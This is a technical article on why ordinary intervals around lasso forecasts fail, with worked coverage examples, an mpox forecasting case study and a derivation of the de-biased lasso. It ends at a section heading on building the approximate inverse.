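# De-biased lasso and Bayesian intervals for penalised regression forecasts

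## Penalised regression forecasts and the intervals they need

Penalised regression methods fit linear models with many predictors, sometimes more predictors than observations. Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients that best fit the sample, while penalised regression adds a penalty for large coefficients, which pulls the estimates towards zero. The best-known version, the lasso, sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Robert Tibshirani proposed it in 1996. Economists use these regressions to forecast variables such as inflation and unemployment from a hundred or more monthly series, and the forecasts are often good. Trustworthy intervals for the forecasts, or for individual coefficients, are harder to get. Two approaches aim to provide them. The de-biased lasso corrects the lasso's coefficients after the fit, and Bayesian shrinkage models describe every coefficient by a probability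 distribution from the start.

Both build on the linear model

y_t = x_t'β + u_t,  t = 1, …, T,

where y_t is the series to forecast, x_t holds N predictors, β holds their coefficients and u_t is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Stacking the T observations gives a vector y and a T × N matrix X. To forecast h periods ahead, the forecaster fills x_t with values already known h periods before y_t. N can be large: Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, forecast next month's change in the US unemployment rate from 130 monthly series that start in 1960.

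### What goes wrong with least squares

Every coefficient costs something to estimate, and with least squares the bill grows much faster than N. For independent observations and Gaussian predictors with mean zero the cost has an exact formula, which Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, uses as a reference point. The expected squared forecast error exceeds the noise variance σ² by

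σ²N / (T − N − 1),

provided T is larger than N + 1. A short proof appears in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026). Given X, the estimation error of the coefficients has covariance σ²(X'X)⁻¹. Forecasting at a fresh set of predictors with covariance matrix Σ turns this into σ² times the trace of Σ(X'X)⁻¹. For Gaussian predictors (X'X)⁻¹ averages to Σ⁻¹/(T − N − 1), and what remains is the trace of an N × N identity matrix, which is N.

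When T = 200, using ten predictors raises the expected squared error about 5% above the noise variance σ². With 100 predictors the expected squared error is twice σ², and with 190 it exceeds σ² by 21 times σ². Once N reaches T, the model fits the sample perfectly, including the noise. When N exceeds T, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit it perfectly, and the least-squares criterion does not distinguish among them.

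Gaussian predictors are close to the best case for least squares. Mourtada proves that the added error of least squares is at least σ²N/(T − N + 1) whatever the distribution of the predictors. He also proves that, in a correctly specified linear model with no restrictions on β, no other method has a smaller worst-case error. A method can therefore beat least squares only by favouring some kinds of β over others. Penalised regressions favour coefficients that are small, or mostly zero.

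### The lasso and its penalty

Adamek, Smeekes and Wilms (2022), in *Lasso Inference for High-Dimensional Time Series*, write the lasso estimate β̂ as the β that minimises

(1/T)||y − Xβ||² + 2λ||β||₁,

where ||β||₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. The first term measures fit, the second charges for size, and λ sets the rate of the charge.

The effect of the lasso penalty is easiest to see when the predictors are uncorrelated in the sample and scaled so that X'X/T is the identity matrix. The problem then splits into N separate ones, and in each the lasso moves the least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ, stopping if it reaches zero. With λ = 0.1, a least-squares coefficient of 0.5 becomes 0.4 and one of 0.06 becomes 0, so the lasso shrinks and selects in the same step. It takes 0.1 off the large coefficient even if 0.5 is the true value, and this systematic pull towards zero is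 called shrinkage bias. Correlated predictors make the arithmetic messier, but the lasso still shrinks and selects.

The lasso is the same as least squares when λ = 0. Above a certain λ, every coefficient is zero and the forecast no longer responds to the predictors. Chi and colleagues penalise squared coefficients instead of absolute values, and describe the same two extremes as a trade-off between variance and bias. A forecaster wants a λ between these extremes, but no formula reliably gives the right value.

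The usual answer is to try out a grid of values on past data in the order in which the data arrived. Shuffled cross-validation would let later months help to predict earlier ones. BigVAR, an R package for penalised models of several series, uses this rolling scheme by default:

1. Split the sample into thirds.
2. For each λ on the grid, stand at a date t in the middle third, fit the model to the data up to t, forecast period t + 1 and record the squared error. Move on one period and repeat.
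3. Keep the λ with the smallest average squared error.
4. Run the same exercise over the last third with that λ, to measure how well the forecasts do.

The final step needs fresh data because λ was tuned on the middle third, so the errors there are misleadingly small. Chi and colleagues tune on forecasts for 1980 to 1999 and evaluate their models only on later ones. The grid of λ values can also be too narrow. In BigVAR's worked example, with three simulated series, the procedure picks the smallest of ten values of λ and keeps 85% of the coefficients. The developers advise repeating the search with a deeper grid when the chosen value is at the edge.

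Many of the applications are vector autoregressions (VARs), in which each of several series is regressed on past values of all of them. With K series and L lags, each equation has KL coefficients plus an intercept, so the system has K²L coefficients plus K intercepts. Three series with two lags need seven parameters per equation. Twenty monthly series with twelve lags need 241, one more than the number of months in twenty years. Adamek and colleagues treat a VAR one equation at a time, so each equation is a regression of the form above with N = KL, and everything said about the lasso applies.

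Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, forecast US inflation, industrial production growth and the federal funds rate up to a year ahead, with targets from 2020 to 2024. They compared a lasso, fitted separately for each horizon, with two small transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. Relative to a forecast of no change, the lasso's root mean squared error averaged 0.795 across series and horizons, against 0.926 and 0.987 for the transformers. However, the transformer with the higher average error beat the lasso in seven of eight comparisons on inflation and production, and did much worse on the interest rate. In a separate exercise on US macroeconomic data, *Beyond the Oracle Property* (2025) reports a root mean squared error of 0.73 for the adaptive lasso, a variant that penalises some coefficients more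 than others, and 0.82 for least squares. All these results measure the accuracy of point forecasts, which can be good even when the intervals around them are poor.

### Sparsity

The lasso relies on sparsity. A coefficient vector is exactly sparse if only s of its N entries are non-zero, with s small. Few people believe this is literally true of an economy, and much of the theory needs only a weaker assumption. *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019) describes approximate sparsity as the case where a few predictors matter substantially and most of the others have very little, but possibly some, explanatory power. Adamek and colleagues make this precise by bounding the sum of |β_j|^r for some r between 0 and 1. At r = 0 the sum counts the non-zero coefficients, so the bound gives exact sparsity. When r is above 0, the bound allows many small non-zero coefficients. For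 example, the coefficients 1, 1/2, 1/4, … are all non-zero, but with r = 1/2 the sum stays below 3.5 however many predictors there are.

Assuming exact sparsity and conditions on the predictors and the noise, Adamek and colleagues bound the average squared error of the fitted values x_t'β̂ by a constant times λ²s, and the summed absolute errors of the coefficients by a constant times λs. These bounds show that the lasso can work with N above T, but they don't give an interval because the constants are unknown.

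Researchers disagree about whether economic data are sparse. Chi and colleagues see neither strong theory nor evidence for sparse forecasting models, because macroeconomic series move together and many contain the same information. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (2020) describes the best-known test, which found no sparse pattern in five of six economic applications, and then examines how much that result depends on the prior used.

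Forecasts may suffer little when the sparsity assumption fails. Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman (2025), in *Bad estimation, good prediction*, study data in which a few hidden factors drive both the outcome and all the predictors. The best linear forecast then uses nearly every predictor a little, so no sparse β̂ can be close to it, but the lasso still predicts well because a handful of predictors reveals the factors. In their simulated example, the elastic net, which mixes the lasso's penalty with one on squared coefficients, estimated the coefficients better, while the lasso forecast better. Intervals for the forecast and for a coefficient can therefore differ greatly in reliability, even when they come from the same fit.

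### Three intervals and one forecast error

It matters which of three intervals is wanted. A confidence interval for a coefficient is a range for a fixed number β_j, such as the weight of last month's interest rate in a forecast of inflation. A confidence interval for the conditional mean is a range for x_{T+1}'β, the forecast that someone who knew β would make. A prediction interval is a range for y_{T+1}, the future value. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, separates prediction intervals from the other two because a future value is still random when the forecast is made, while a coefficient is fixed but unknown.

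In ordinary least squares the two ranges around a forecast differ by a single term. Writing H for x_{T+1}'(X'X)⁻¹x_{T+1}, course notes from McGill University give them, in essence, as

- confidence interval for the conditional mean: x_{T+1}'β̂ ± t √(σ̂²H)
- prediction interval: x_{T+1}'β̂ ± t √(σ̂²(1 + H))

where σ̂² estimates σ² and t is a quantile of the t distribution, near 1.96 for a 95% interval in a large sample. The added 1 is the new noise. With σ = 1, four predictors and 100 observations, H is typically about 0.04, so the half-widths are roughly 0.39 and 2.00. More data can shrink the first towards zero. The second never falls below 1.96.

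That is why forecasters with small models often ignore estimation error. Chatfield thinks this is usually adequate, except in samples below about 50, especially when the model has many parameters. When N is close to T, ignoring estimation error is usually inadequate.

The penalty brings further trouble, which the forecast error makes visible. For the forecast x_{T+1}'β̂,

y_{T+1} − x_{T+1}'β̂ = u_{T+1} + x_{T+1}'(β − β̂).

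The term u_{T+1} is new noise, and no method removes it. The other term combines estimation noise, shrinkage bias and selection uncertainty. Estimation noise arises because another sample would have given a somewhat different β̂. Shrinkage bias means that the lasso's β̂ would not equal β even when averaged over many samples. Selection uncertainty arises because another sample could have led the lasso to keep different predictors. It isn't a separate item to add to the other two, because dropping a predictor that matters adds bias and switching between near-duplicates adds noise. Chi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the lasso forecast macroeconomic series about as well as a penalty on squared coefficients did, but its choice of predictors was unstable.

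If the new noise is independent of the sample, the expected squared forecast error for a given x_{T+1} is σ² plus the variance of x_{T+1}'β̂ plus the square of its bias. Least squares has no bias but, with many predictors, a very large variance. The lasso accepts some bias to reduce the variance, which usually improves the forecast. The standard interval formulas ignore this bias and treat the chosen predictors as if they had been fixed in advance. All of this assumes that β does not change. Chatfield lists a changing environment and uncertainty about the model among the reasons prediction intervals tend to be too narrow in practice.

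### Coverage and width

The test of an interval is its coverage, the share of cases in which it contains its target. In *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging*, Qu, Wang and Zhang (2025) require a prediction interval to contain the future outcome with probability at least 1 − α, where α = 0.05 for a 95% interval. They also report interval length, because a very wide interval almost always contains the outcome.

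Bias and variance in the forecast both reduce the coverage of an interval that ignores them. Suppose all errors are normal, σ = 1, and the forecast x_{T+1}'β̂ has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a bias of 0.5. A nominal 95% interval that allows only for new noise is the forecast ± 1.96. The forecast error has a mean of magnitude 0.5 and a variance of 1.25, so this interval covers about 89% of outcomes. Without the bias it would cover 92%. Restoring 95% coverage around the same forecast requires ± 2.40, which increases the interval's width from 3.92 to 4.80.

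In the same case, a forecaster who knows the standard deviation of 0.5 reports a confidence interval of ± 0.98 for the conditional mean, but its coverage is only 83%. In a prediction interval, new noise is large enough to mask much of the bias's effect on coverage, but intervals for the conditional mean or a coefficient don't include that noise.

### Priors, posteriors and credible intervals

Bayesian statistics offers another way to construct an interval. The analyst chooses a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values of β are plausible before seeing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the data under each possible β, and rescales the product to give the posterior distribution. Suppose the prior for one coefficient is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the data alone give an estimate of 0.6 with a standard error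 of 0.5. The prior and the data then have equal weight, so the posterior has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.35, and its 95% credible interval runs from −0.39 to 0.99. Given this prior and these data, the coefficient has a 95% probability of lying in that interval, but intervals constructed this way need not contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Qu and colleagues note that credible intervals from Bayesian model averaging, which weights several models by their posterior probabilities, generally require a correctly specified model to achieve that coverage.

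The de-biased lasso is meant to correct the interval for a single coefficient by adding back an estimate of the shrinkage caused by the penalty. Bayesian shrinkage models average over the coefficients and sets of predictors that are plausible given the data, then add the noise in the new observation, with the aim of correcting the whole forecast distribution.

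## Why ordinary intervals around lasso forecasts fail

The usual 95% interval in least squares is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This assumes that the estimate is centred on the true value and roughly normally distributed, but a lasso estimate is generally neither.

### Shrinkage puts the interval in the wrong place

Suppose again that the predictors are uncorrelated and standardised, with T = 100, σ = 1 and normal noise. Each least-squares coefficient then has a standard error of σ/√T = 0.1, and an interval of ± 0.196 around it covers the true value in 95% of samples. If the true coefficient is 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the least-squares coefficient varies around 0.5 and the lasso subtracts 0.2 from it, so the lasso estimate varies around 0.3. An interval of ± 0.196 around the lasso estimate contains 0.5 only if the estimate lies between 0.304 and 0.696, which happens in about 48%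 of samples.

Coverage depends on the size of the shrinkage in standard errors, λ√T/σ, which is 2 here. With λ = 0.1 the coverage would be 83%, and with λ = 0.3 it would be 15%. Values of λ in this range are ordinary. If 100 predictors are irrelevant, noise alone typically makes the largest of their least-squares coefficients about 0.27, so λ must be at least that large to remove them all. A longer sample does not help by itself, because coverage stays at 48% if λ falls in proportion to 1/√T and goes to zero if λ falls more slowly.

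An interval of ± 0.364 around the lasso estimate would cover 0.5 in 95% of samples, but it is nearly twice as wide as the least-squares interval. Moving the centre allows a narrower interval. In this example, adding 0.2 back to a positive lasso estimate gives the least-squares coefficient. The de-biased lasso extends this correction to correlated predictors and to cases where N exceeds T.

Shrinkage in several coefficients can add up in a forecast. Suppose five predictors each have a true coefficient of 0.5 and are all currently one standard deviation above their means. The conditional mean x_{T+1}'β is then 2.5, while the lasso forecast averages 1.5. The bias of 1 is more than four times the forecast's standard deviation of 0.22, so the usual confidence interval for the conditional mean contains it less than 1% of the time. The usual prediction interval, about ± 2.01 around the forecast,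 covers 84% of outcomes.

If the predictors are independent and normal, the same prediction interval covers about 93% of outcomes, averaged over all predictor values. In most periods some predictors are above their means and others below, so their biases partly cancel. The overall rate hides how the interval does worst when the predictors together imply an unusually high or low outcome, because the lasso then pulls the forecast furthest towards the average.

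### The lump at zero

Selection changes the shape of the distribution. Pötscher and Leeb (2007), in *On the Distribution of Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, work out the exact distribution of the lasso estimate for uncorrelated predictors, normal noise and known σ. In the notation used here, the lasso sets coefficient j to zero with probability

Φ(√T(λ − β_j)/σ) − Φ(√T(−λ − β_j)/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The table applies this formula to the example above and adds the coverage of the naive interval, counting samples in which the estimate is zero.

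| True coefficient | Chance that the lasso estimate is zero | Coverage of the estimate ± 0.196 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 48% |
| 0.3 | 16% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 48% |

No row has 95% coverage. When the true coefficient is at most 0.196, the interval around an estimate of exactly zero still contains the true value, so the interval almost never misses. Just above 0.196, the interval around a zero estimate no longer contains the true value, and coverage drops at once to 48%.

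The two kinds of error can offset each other in an average. With 90 coefficients at zero and 10 at 0.5, average coverage is 94.8%, even though the naive interval misses each nonzero coefficient about half the time. A simulation study that reported only the average would make the naive interval look reliable.

When the true coefficient is 0.2, half of all samples give an estimate of exactly zero. The estimates from the other half form the right-hand side of a bell curve that peaks at zero. This distribution is not normal, and Pötscher and Leeb prove that a larger sample does not generally make it normal, however the forecaster tunes λ.

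As T grows, λ can shrink in two ways. Under conservative tuning, √Tλ approaches a finite number, and an irrelevant predictor always has some chance of staying in the model. Under consistent tuning, √Tλ grows without limit, and that chance goes to zero, but the lasso also removes relevant predictors whose coefficients are smaller than λ. For example, with T = 10,000, σ = 1 and λ = 0.05, a true coefficient of 0.03 is three standard errors from zero. A t-test would usually detect it, but the lasso drops it in 98% of samples.

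This is why Pötscher and Leeb object to the common use of the oracle property as reassurance. An estimator has this property if, for any fixed β, it behaves as the sample grows as though the forecaster had known which coefficients were zero. But at every sample size, some non-zero coefficients are small enough for the estimator to miss. Under consistent tuning, the worst-case error over all coefficients shrinks only as fast as λ, which is slower than the 1/√T rate of least squares.

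Pötscher and Leeb prove that no method can reliably estimate the odd shape of the penalised estimate's distribution from the data. Intuitively, this is because the shape depends on √Tβ_j/σ, the true coefficient measured in standard errors, and the data determine that number only to within about one unit, however large T is. In this example, a one-unit increase, from a true coefficient of 0.2 to 0.3, cuts the chance of a zero estimate from 50% to 16%. The result does not rule out good intervals around some other estimate, and here least squares provides one.

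### Bootstrapping and refitting

Analysts usually turn to the bootstrap when a formula fails. In the basic residual bootstrap, the analyst fits the lasso, draws residuals at random with replacement, adds them to the fitted values to make an artificial sample, and fits the lasso again. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of new estimates around the original estimate, which is used to approximate the unknown distribution of the original estimate around β.

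Arindam Chatterjee and Soumendra Lahiri proved in 2010 that this method can fail when one or more true coefficients are zero, even with unlimited data. Suppose a true coefficient is zero, but noise makes the least-squares coefficient 0.25 and the lasso estimate 0.05. The artificial samples then come from a model in which the coefficient is 0.05. Most of the bootstrap estimates are zero, as most lasso estimates would be in fresh real data. A zero is exactly right for the real data, but the bootstrap counts it as an error of 0.05, which is half a standard error in this example. If λ falls in proportion to 1/√T, more data do not remove the discrepancy, because the lasso estimate, and therefore the error assigned to a zero, still varies between samples on the scale of the standard error.

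Large coefficients have a different problem if the analyst takes the interval directly from the bootstrap estimates. If the true coefficient is 0.5, a typical lasso estimate is 0.3. The bootstrap then generates artificial samples using 0.3 as the true value, and the lasso shrinks it again, to about 0.1. The middle 95% of the bootstrap estimates run from 0 to about 0.3, which excludes 0.5. Drawing residuals independently also destroys any serial correlation in them. Some bootstraps do work for time series, but they start from a de-biased estimate.

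Another common fix is to let the lasso choose the predictors and then refit the chosen ones by least squares. With uncorrelated predictors, this is the hard thresholding that Pötscher and Leeb analyse. It keeps a least-squares coefficient if its absolute value exceeds λ and sets it to zero otherwise. Refitting removes the shrinkage from the selected coefficients, and in the example it restores coverage to 95% for a true coefficient of 0.5.

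The chance of dropping a predictor is the same as before, but the usual formula does not account for it. The lasso keeps an irrelevant predictor only if its least-squares coefficient exceeds 0.2 in absolute value. Its refitted interval of ± 0.196 therefore never contains zero, so every irrelevant predictor the lasso keeps looks statistically significant. The lasso keeps a predictor with a true coefficient of 0.1 in 16% of samples. In those samples, the estimate is at least twice the true value in absolute size, and the interval contains the true value 84% of the time. In the remaining 84% of samples, the refitted model omits the predictor, and the formula includes no uncertainty about the omission.

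BigVAR offers refitting as an option that is off by default, and another setting blends the refitted coefficients with the penalised ones (Nicholson, Matteson and Bien, *Dimension Reduction Methods for Multivariate Time Series*, 2026). With λ at two standard errors as above, refitting raises the expected squared error of an irrelevant coefficient from 0.01 to 0.26, in units of σ²/T, and lowers that of a large coefficient from 5 to 1. Refitting therefore makes the forecast worse once there are more than about 16 irrelevant predictors for each strong one. Choosing a larger λ before refitting reduces the added error, but it also sets more of the moderate coefficients to zero.

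### An applied case: forecasting mpox

A recent public-health study shows how these problems arise in practice. In *Early warning of Mpox outbreaks in U.S. jurisdictions using Lasso Vector Autoregression*, Craddock, Wertheim and colleagues (2026) forecast weekly cases of mpox, a viral disease that spreads mainly through close physical contact. They modelled the eight US jurisdictions with the most cases in 2023 and 2024: New York City, Los Angeles County, San Diego County, and the states of Texas, Florida, Illinois, Georgia and Washington. Counts were low, and San Diego County never had more than twelve cases in a week during the study period.

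The model is a VAR with 25 weekly lags of all eight series, so each equation has 200 lag coefficients. The data start in January 2023, and the first 25 weeks serve only as lags. That leaves roughly 25 to 30 usable weeks for the earliest forecasts and about 70 for the last ones, in November 2024. Both are far too few for least squares. The researchers smoothed the counts with a centred four-week moving average, took first differences, chose λ by cross-validation and fitted the lasso with BigVAR. They made 42 rolling forecasts for 2024, each two weeks ahead, and refitted the model every time.

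The baselines were a lasso that used only a jurisdiction's own past and a naive forecast equal to the average of the previous four weeks. Because health departments care most about rising cases, Craddock and colleagues weighted each error by that week's increase in smoothed cases and gave no weight to weeks without an increase.

| Weighted by the rise in cases | VAR lasso | Own-lags lasso | Naive average |
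|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.42 | 1.52 | 1.64 |
| Bias | −0.19 | −0.56 | −0.80 |

The VAR lasso's weighted root mean squared error was 12% lower than the own-lags lasso's and 16% lower than the naive average's. It beat the own-lags lasso in six of the eight jurisdictions, with the largest gain, 44%, in Washington. It did worse by 8% in Georgia and by 14% in Florida, where the naive average also beat it. All three methods forecast too few cases on this measure, which is hard to avoid when the weights emphasise the weeks in which cases rose.

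These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Craddock and colleagues compared no smoothing with smoothing windows of two to five weeks on the same 42 forecasts, and kept the four-week window because it gave the lowest error. A centred average also uses data from later weeks, so if they smoothed the whole series before splitting it, as the order of their steps suggests, the last training weeks contained some information from after the forecast date.

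For San Diego County, the largest coefficients were on cases in Illinois 23 and 24 weeks earlier. Genetic evidence supports this link. Of 29 virus genomes from the county, 19 belonged to one cluster, which the researchers traced to virus circulating in Illinois in April 2023, about six months before. The match is impressive given that the model chose from 200 candidates, but it concerns one outbreak and one pair of places. It also does not show how precisely the model estimated the coefficients or how often another sample would have led to the same choice.

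The supplement to the study explains how the team built its 95% prediction intervals:

1. Fit the model to the differenced series and forecast the change in week t + 1, with an interval from BigVAR.
2. Add that forecast to the data as if it were an observation, refit the model, and forecast the change in week t + 2, again with an interval.
3. Add the two variances to get the variance of the total change over two weeks.

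The second step treats a forecast as observed data, so it leaves out the effect of the first week's error on the second week. Suppose each weekly change equals half of the previous change plus new noise with variance σ². If the first forecast misses by u_{t+1}, half of that error carries into the second week's change, and the total error is 1.5u_{t+1} + u_{t+2}. Its variance is 3.25σ², but the three steps give 2σ². Even if the coefficients were known exactly, a nominal 95% interval would cover only 88% of outcomes. If changes tended to reverse instead, the interval would be too wide.

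Craddock and colleagues write that their intervals may be too narrow because the calculation leaves out the covariance between the two steps and the uncertainty from model selection. They add that prediction intervals from penalised regressions don't capture variable selection, shrinkage bias or the full uncertainty in the parameters. They suggest bootstrap resampling, the de-biased lasso and Bayesian methods for future work. They report no coverage figures, so we don't know how far coverage falls short.

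Smoothing is another likely reason for narrow intervals, though the supplement does not list it. Averaging over four weeks halves the standard deviation of independent weekly noise, so the residuals of a model for smoothed counts understate how much the reported counts vary. The intervals for the own-lags benchmark don't offer a clean comparison, because they come from an ordinary autoregression fitted by maximum likelihood without a penalty.

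### A check on BigVAR's printed intervals

The first two steps above take their intervals from BigVAR's prediction function. Its worked example, which has 100 observations, prints enough output for a simple check. The one-step forecasts are 0.103, 0.260 and 0.166, and their 95% intervals have half-widths of 0.018, 0.019 and 0.021.

In the same example, the average squared forecast error over the last third of the sample is 0.0373, summed over the three series. That is 0.0124 per series, or a root mean squared error of about 0.11. If forecast errors are normal with that standard deviation, a 95% prediction interval needs a half-width of about 0.22, eleven times the 0.02 that the function prints. An interval of ± 0.02 would contain the next observation about 14% of the time. The model's errors within the sample are of similar size. Four of the first five residuals printed for the first series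 are larger than 0.018 in absolute value.

The label could be part of the explanation, since Nicholson and colleagues call the output a "95 percent confidence interval", which could mean a range for the conditional mean that leaves out new noise. Even so, the numbers look small. Each equation has 13 coefficients, including the intercept, and 96 usable observations, so the term H in the least-squares formula averages 13/96, or about 0.14, which implies a half-width of roughly 0.08. Least squares is a fair guide to how much the lasso's forecasts vary here because the lasso kept most of the coefficients. H can be well below its average when the predictors are close to their means, but the half-width falls to about 0.02 only in the most favourable case.

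The arithmetic does not identify the cause, and one worked example is weak evidence about other data. But users of any such package can use the same arithmetic as a quick test, comparing the printed half-width with about twice the root mean squared error of past forecasts. A more direct check is to count how many past outcomes the intervals would have contained.

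## How the de-biased lasso corrects a coefficient

When predictors are uncorrelated, adding λ back to a positive lasso coefficient gives the least-squares coefficient. When they are correlated, λ is generally the wrong correction because shrinking one coefficient also affects the estimates of the others. The de-biased lasso calculates the correction from the lasso's residuals. The original theory assumes independent observations, but Adamek and colleagues later relaxed this assumption for time series.

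### The correction formula

At the lasso's minimum, no small change in a coefficient improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. In symbols, these optimality conditions are

X'(y − Xβ̂)/T = λκ̂,

where entry k of the vector κ̂ equals 1 if β̂_k is positive, −1 if it is negative, and some number between −1 and 1 if it is zero. For predictors with mean zero, the left-hand side holds their covariances with the residuals. Least squares makes all of these zero. The lasso leaves a covariance of λ or −λ for every predictor it keeps, so its residuals still contain some of the signal that the penalty removed.

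Replacing y with Xβ + u and writing Σ̂ for X'X/T gives

λκ̂ = Σ̂(β − β̂) + X'u/T.

The vector β − β̂ is what the analyst would like to add to the lasso estimate. If Σ̂ had an inverse, multiplying both sides by it would isolate β − β̂, apart from noise. When N exceeds T there is no inverse, so the de-biased lasso uses an approximate one, Θ̂:

b = β̂ + Θ̂X'(y − Xβ̂)/T.

*On asymptotically optimal confidence regions and tests for high-dimensional models* (van de Geer, Bühlmann and colleagues, 2013) gives this derivation. If N is below T and Θ̂ is the exact inverse of Σ̂, the formula returns the least-squares estimate for any λ.

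### Computing the interval for one coefficient

X_j is the column of X that holds predictor j, and X_{−j} is the matrix of the other N − 1 columns. The calculation has five steps.

1. Fit the lasso of y on all N predictors. Keep the coefficients β̂ and the residuals y − Xβ̂.
2. Run the nodewise regression for predictor j, a lasso of X_j on X_{−j} with its own penalty λ_j. Keep its coefficients γ̂_j and its residuals z_j = X_j − X_{−j}γ̂_j.
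3. Compute τ̂_j² = ||z_j||²/T + λ_j||γ̂_j||₁, the residual variance plus a penalty term. Row j of Θ̂ has 1/τ̂_j² in position j and −γ̂_{jk}/τ̂_j² in every other position k.
4. Multiply this row by X'(y − Xβ̂)/T and add the result to β̂_j, which gives b_j.
5. Estimate σ and compute the standard error σ̂√(Ω̂_jj/T), where Ω̂_jj = (||z_j||²/T)/τ̂_j⁴. The 95% interval is b_j ± 1.96 standard errors.

One coefficient needs two lasso fits, and all N coefficients need N + 1.

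The residuals z_j contain the part of predictor j that the other predictors do not explain, and only this part can separate the effect of predictor j from theirs. Least squares also relies on this part, but obtains it from a regression without a penalty. When the other predictors outnumber the observations, they generally fit X_j perfectly, so the unpenalised residuals are zero and cannot be used to estimate the coefficient. The penalty in step 2 prevents a perfect fit and so preserves some variation in z_j.

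The penalty term in step 3 sets the scale. The optimality conditions of the nodewise regression imply that τ̂_j² equals z_j'X_j/T, the covariance between the predictor and its own residuals. Dividing by it makes entry j of the row Θ̂_jΣ̂ exactly 1, as it would be with a true inverse. It also allows a shorter form of step 4:

b_j = β̂_j + z_j'(y − Xβ̂) / z_j'X_j.

The correction is therefore the slope from relating what the lasso left unexplained in y to what the other predictors left unexplained in X_j.

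To estimate the noise level σ, van de Geer and colleagues use the scaled lasso, a variant that estimates σ and the coefficients together. They use tenfold cross-validation to choose one value of λ_j for all the nodewise regressions.

### Two predictors without noise

Suppose two standardised predictors have a sample correlation of 0.5 and true coefficients of 0.5 and 0.2, and there is no noise. Least squares would recover the coefficients exactly. With λ = 0.1, the lasso keeps both predictors, and its optimality conditions give estimates of 0.433 and 0.133. Each coefficient shrinks by 0.067, which is less than λ because the predictors are positively correlated, so each picks up part of the effect lost by shrinking the other.

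Both entries of X'(y − Xβ̂)/T are 0.1. The first row of the exact inverse of Σ̂ is (1.333, −0.667), so the correction to the first coefficient is 0.1 × (1.333 − 0.667) = 0.067, which returns it to 0.5. Adding 0.1 instead, as one would with uncorrelated predictors, gives 0.533, which is too high.

With λ_j = 0.1, the nodewise lasso regression of the first predictor on the second shrinks the slope from 0.5 to 0.4. The residual variance is 1 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4² = 0.76, and the penalty term is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so τ̂_j² = 0.80. The first row of the approximate inverse is therefore (1, −0.4)/0.80 = (1.25, −0.5). The correction is 0.1 × (1.25 − 0.5) = 0.075, which gives b_1 = 0.508 and reduces the error from 0.067 to 0.008.

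With noise of σ = 1 and T = 100, step 5 gives Ω̂_jj = 0.76/0.64 = 1.19 and a standard error of 0.109, slightly below the 0.115 of least squares. This gain in precision isn't real, because whenever the lasso keeps both predictors with positive signs, it always subtracts 0.067 from the least-squares coefficient and the correction always adds back 0.075. In those samples b_1 is the least-squares coefficient plus 0.008, so it varies exactly as much. The nominal 95% interval covers the truth in about 94% of samples. The shortfall is small here, but it shows that the standard error leaves out some of the variation in b_1.

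### The remainder

To find the error of the corrected estimate, subtract β from both sides of the formula for b and substitute y = Xβ + u:

b − β = (β̂ − β) + Θ̂Σ̂(β − β̂) + Θ̂X'u/T
= Θ̂X'u/T − (Θ̂Σ̂ − I)(β̂ − β).

This identity holds without any assumption about sparsity or sample size. The nodewise regressions use only the predictors, so Θ̂ does not depend on the noise. If the noise is normal, Θ̂X'u/T is therefore exactly normal given X, with mean zero and the variance given in step 5. The other term, the remainder, depends on the lasso's errors, which are neither normal nor centred on zero, and the interval does not account for it. In the noise-free example, the remainder is the whole error of 0.008.

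The remainder is a product of two errors, one in the approximate inverse and one in the lasso estimate. For coefficient j, it cannot exceed the largest entry in row j of Θ̂Σ̂ − I times the sum of the lasso's absolute errors. Entry j of that row is zero because of the scaling by τ̂_j². The optimality conditions of the nodewise regression keep all the others at or below λ_j/τ̂_j² in absolute value. Hence

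|remainder_j| ≤ (λ_j/τ̂_j²) × ||β̂ − β||₁.

In the example this bound is 0.125 × 0.133 = 0.017, twice the actual remainder.

By the lasso bound given earlier, ||β̂ − β||₁ is at most a constant times λs. Both penalties have to be of the order √(log N/T), roughly the size of the largest of N covariances that arise by chance. Multiplying everything together bounds the remainder by a constant times s log N/T. The standard error is proportional to 1/√T. For the interval to work, the remainder must be small relative to the standard error, which means that

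s log N / √T

must be small.

That condition is demanding. With 240 months of data and 130 predictors, log N/√T is 0.31, so s log N/√T exceeds 1 once four coefficients are non-zero. The lasso's own accuracy depends on s log N/T, which is then only 0.08. So a lasso can estimate β quite well while its corrected coefficients still have poor intervals. Quadrupling the amount of data only doubles the number of non-zero coefficients that the condition allows.

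The condition describes how the bound behaves as the sample grows, so it is little guide to the size of the remainder in any particular sample. With T = 100, N = 500 and s = 3, van de Geer and colleagues' explicit bound allows a remainder of about 70 standard errors, even with favourable values for every constant. Actual remainders are far smaller, but measuring them requires simulations.

### Uniform validity

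The oracle property concerns one fixed β at a time, so errors can still be large at some β however long the sample is. Uniform validity requires the largest error in the normal approximation, over all β with at most s non-zero entries, to go to zero as T grows. A single sample size is then large enough for the approximation to be accurate at all these β, including those with coefficients near the lasso's threshold.

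The de-biased lasso has this property because the main term in its error, Θ̂X'u/T, has a distribution that does not depend on β, and the bound on the remainder depends on how many coefficients are non-zero but not on their sizes. With uncorrelated predictors, b_j is the least-squares coefficient, and its interval covers the true value 95% of the time whether that value is 0, 0.2 or 0.5.

The drawback is that the interval for an irrelevant predictor is as wide as the interval for a relevant one. This width shrinks like 1/√T, without the factor √(log N) that appears in the lasso's error bounds (lecture notes, *Inference in high-dimensional regression*). Uniformity holds only for sparse β, so it does not cover cases where most predictors have small effects.

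### Three ways to build the approximate inverse

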